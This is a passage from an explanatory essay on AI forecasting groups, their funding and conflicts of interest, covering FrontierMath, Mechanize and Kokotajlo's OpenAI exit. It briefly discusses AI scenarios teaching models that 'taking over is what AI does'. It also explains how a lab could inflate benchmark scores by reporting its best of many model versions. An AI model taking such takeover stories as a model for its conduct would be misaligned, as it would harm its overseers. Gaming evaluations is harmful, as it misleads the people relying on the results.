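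A forecasting project that could move the estimate only to 10% or 30% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the funder would choose the programme either way. If the project instead had a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate to 65% and otherwise lowered it to 5%, it could change the decision. At 65%, the programme's expected value falls to $4.8 million, so switching to the grants gains $1.2 million. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth $300,000, which is the most the funder should pay for the project.

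The replies to Emrik fit this example. One commenter argued that forecasts were valuable to customers like the Future Fund, which might spend almost all its money on AI if its estimate of the danger became much higher. Another thought that forecasts of nuclear risk had affected some decisions. Emrik soon partly conceded, writing that the details of particular cases would usually outweigh such general arguments. That left the claim that forecasting is wasteful for people who have already settled on direct work and don't expect new evidence to change their minds.

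After *AI 2027* came out, a critic argued that many of the details in long scenarios were impossible to predict and that many others would make no difference to anyone who could affect the race to AGI. The critic wanted people to spend more time meeting policymakers and preparing plans for a sudden change in political will.

Marcus Abramovitch went much further in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post from the spring of 2026, around the time Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. He estimated that donors connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He credited other causes with getting hens out of cages and saving some 200,000 lives from malaria, but he knew of hardly any decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved.

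He thought forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve, as blockchain enthusiasts had. If forecasts were so useful, he argued, donors would pay teams to answer important questions, but much of the money had gone to platforms and software. He suspected the funding continued because forecasting is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

Rosenberg accepted many of these criticisms but thought Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison. He argued that forecasting research, like the global statistics website *Our World in Data*, helps many people a little, which makes its benefits hard to count. Abramovitch replied that counting them was still possible, and he wanted the institute to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much its work had raised the chance of that change. He also warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting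 should expect to overrate it.

Another commenter noticed that Rosenberg's defence was mostly about AI, and argued that if the institute's work was a branch of AI safety, it should compete with other AI safety work for donors' money. Rosenberg broadly agreed. He wanted "AI measurement" to have its own share of the funding, alongside governance and technical research.

Lifland partly agreed with Abramovitch. He wrote in the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the forum LessWrong that he was much more excited about work like *AI 2027*, which introduces new ways of thinking, than about combining many people's quick estimates. He still ran annual surveys of AI forecasts to show how fast AI was progressing compared with expectations and to find out who predicts its progress well, but he did not expect the answers to be directly useful for important decisions.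 He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and called the decision to run it borderline.

Abramovitch was mainly attacking general-purpose forecasting, so his criticism applies less to trend research. Separately, he worried that the early dates in *AI 2027* would prove wrong and make people who warn about AI look silly. Lifland was also quite worried about this, but readers had pleasantly surprised him so far. Many had compared events with the general direction of the story rather than treating its dates as a promise.

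### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Some of the organisations that can pay for advice on AI also have an interest in the results. In the best-known case, Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI revealed the funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI presented o3's score of about 25%.

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and most had reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

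Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's commission. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was holding back those 50 solutions so that it could test models independently. It could publish any model's score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else or to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It had asked for that permission before the launch in November but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

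Epoch AI's explanations changed slightly. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, first wrote that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing who was paying. In a later statement, Epoch AI admitted that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu had also described the held-back problems as a safeguard already in place, but Epoch AI said in the statement that they were unfinished.

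Besiroglu apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to AGI than it was. Marcus demanded to know whether the company had used the material in training, directly or indirectly. An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had not used it to guide o3's development at all.

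A developer that has a copy of a test can benefit from it even without training on it. Suppose a company makes ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of such problems on average. On a 250-problem test, luck alone would typically move a version's score by about 2.5 percentage points. If the company tests all ten and reports only the best score, that score will be about 24%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but a promise not to train on the problems would not have ruled it out.

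o3 later scored less than 19% in Epoch AI's own test. A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs it, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch AI was willing to publish a lower score than its customer had. In June 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that the arrangement had reduced confidence in OpenAI's FrontierMath scores. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and name the funders before release.

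### Mechanize and hiring by belief

In April 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for training AI to do people's jobs. Some people in the AI safety community had seen Epoch AI as part of an effort to prepare for dangerous AI, and they were angry that four of its staff were now trying to automate work sooner.

Sevilla replied that Epoch AI did not aim to launch companies, but that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to go different ways. Another founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Sevilla added that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

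In the forum argument that followed, one critic wanted forecasting groups to hire people with a range of views but also to make sure they didn't later profit from speeding up AI. An opponent thought these aims were incompatible, because a group that hired only people who expected AGI soon would just forecast what it already believed. One of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away, so such a hiring rule would have excluded someone who disagreed.

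The critic answered with a proposal written by ChatGPT, which they said they had read in full and endorsed. Under the proposal, groups would welcome any honest view about timelines but have clear norms, and possibly contracts, against founding companies that undermine the groups' mission. The opponent objected that such contracts would probably be illegal, and that a norm strong enough to work would drive away people who disagreed with it. Another participant pointed out that some people expect AGI to arrive late and still don't want to hasten it, so groups could find more varied views among cautious candidates than the opponent assumed.

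Rules about conduct damage forecasts less than rules about belief, because someone can accept a limit on what they do next without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive. But people who think the danger is small will see less reason to accept the limit, so a strict rule would still shift the staff's average opinion.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI

A forecaster inside an AI company may not be able to publish what they learn. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo described a scenario he wrote at OpenAI that has never been public. Writing it convinced him that once one company had a clear lead, its rivals would start calling for regulation, because slowing the leader would help them. Politicians would have found this useful, but he told outsiders about it only after he left OpenAI.

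Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

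The episode is good evidence that Kokotajlo believed what he said about OpenAI, but little evidence of whether his predicted dates are right. It also shows why readers should ask about a forecaster's former employers as well as the current one. If he had signed the non-disparagement agreement, he could have published forecasts as an apparently independent expert while permanently barred from criticising one of the companies they were about.

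### The worry about speeding up AI

Forecasters with no conflict of interest could still do harm by publishing. In the comments on Epoch AI's 2022 announcement, a reader asked how the organization decided what to release. The Economist had shown Epoch's data on training compute under the title "The blessings of scale", and the reader feared that such work might excite people about building larger models.

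Someone from Epoch AI replied that staff announced what they planned to publish so that colleagues could object. The respondent could recall three detailed discussions about these plans, none of which had substantially changed a publication. On at least three other occasions, Epoch AI had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. But the respondent also argued that the AI safety community had become too secretive. In their view, a public chart was unlikely to make AI companies spend much more, because the companies already had huge incentives to build larger models. They thought people working on safety had less access to the facts and would gain more from seeing them.

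This is a reasonable argument about AI companies, which know their own results before any outsider does. It is less convincing about investors, who may depend on outside research to decide how much to invest in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, a Sequoia Capital fund commissioned Epoch AI in 2025 to research trends in scaling up reinforcement learning. No one has measured whether such research increases investment, and a report that found diminishing returns could reduce it.

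The problem is more acute with benchmarks, because developers can use them to choose between designs. Some critics of Epoch AI over FrontierMath thought a hard, reliable test was scarcer than training data and therefore more useful to OpenAI. They felt that contributors who had hoped to provide an early warning of dangerous AI had instead helped to build it. One forecaster replied that informing the world was probably worth slightly faster AI progress. Epoch AI accepts that some of its projects may advance AI, but takes no position on whether faster progress is good. It chooses projects by whether they improve public understanding.

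Scenario writers face a different version of the worry. Sun asked Kokotajlo whether *AI 2027* could become self-fulfilling if AI models learned from it that taking over is what AI does. Kokotajlo agreed that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but he compared a company that needs to do this to one with raccoons living in its rocket. He said the company should take the raccoons out, but nobody should board the rocket even then, because a company that careless has probably made other mistakes.

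### Safeguards and how well they work

Forecasting groups try to protect their independence mainly by disclosing their interests, publishing their reasoning and taking money from several sources.

Epoch AI has disclosed more about its finances since the FrontierMath affair. It now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and, in most cases, amounts. It also names its clients and the work they paid for, though it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000 and doesn't publish the fees. It discloses that it invests part of its money in AI and chip companies, arguing that the shares would gain value in the situations where its work matters most. But the investments also give it a financial interest in the growth it forecasts, and readers can't judge how strong that interest is because Epoch AI doesn't state how much it holds.

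Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. It also has to come early enough for people to act on it. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems learned of OpenAI's involvement too late to decline the work, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its record score.

Publishing the reasoning behind forecasts is the practice with the best evidence in its favour. The AI Futures Project released its timeline model, which allowed titotal and other critics to find the mistakes in it. Outsiders cannot check a private brief this way. They also cannot check the Forecasting Research Institute's strongest claims of influence, because only its funders have seen the evidence.

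Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50.1 million in donations that Epoch AI lists with amounts. A single grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. Having several funders should make it easier to publish something that one of them dislikes, but Epoch AI could not easily replace Coefficient Giving if they fell out. There is no evidence that the foundation has interfered with Epoch AI's findings.

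Selling more research to clients would reduce this dependence, but it could create conflicts of interest like the one over FrontierMath. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for work by Epoch AI, which also publishes scores for their models. One of OpenAI's contracts in 2026 was for an audit of FrontierMath's data.
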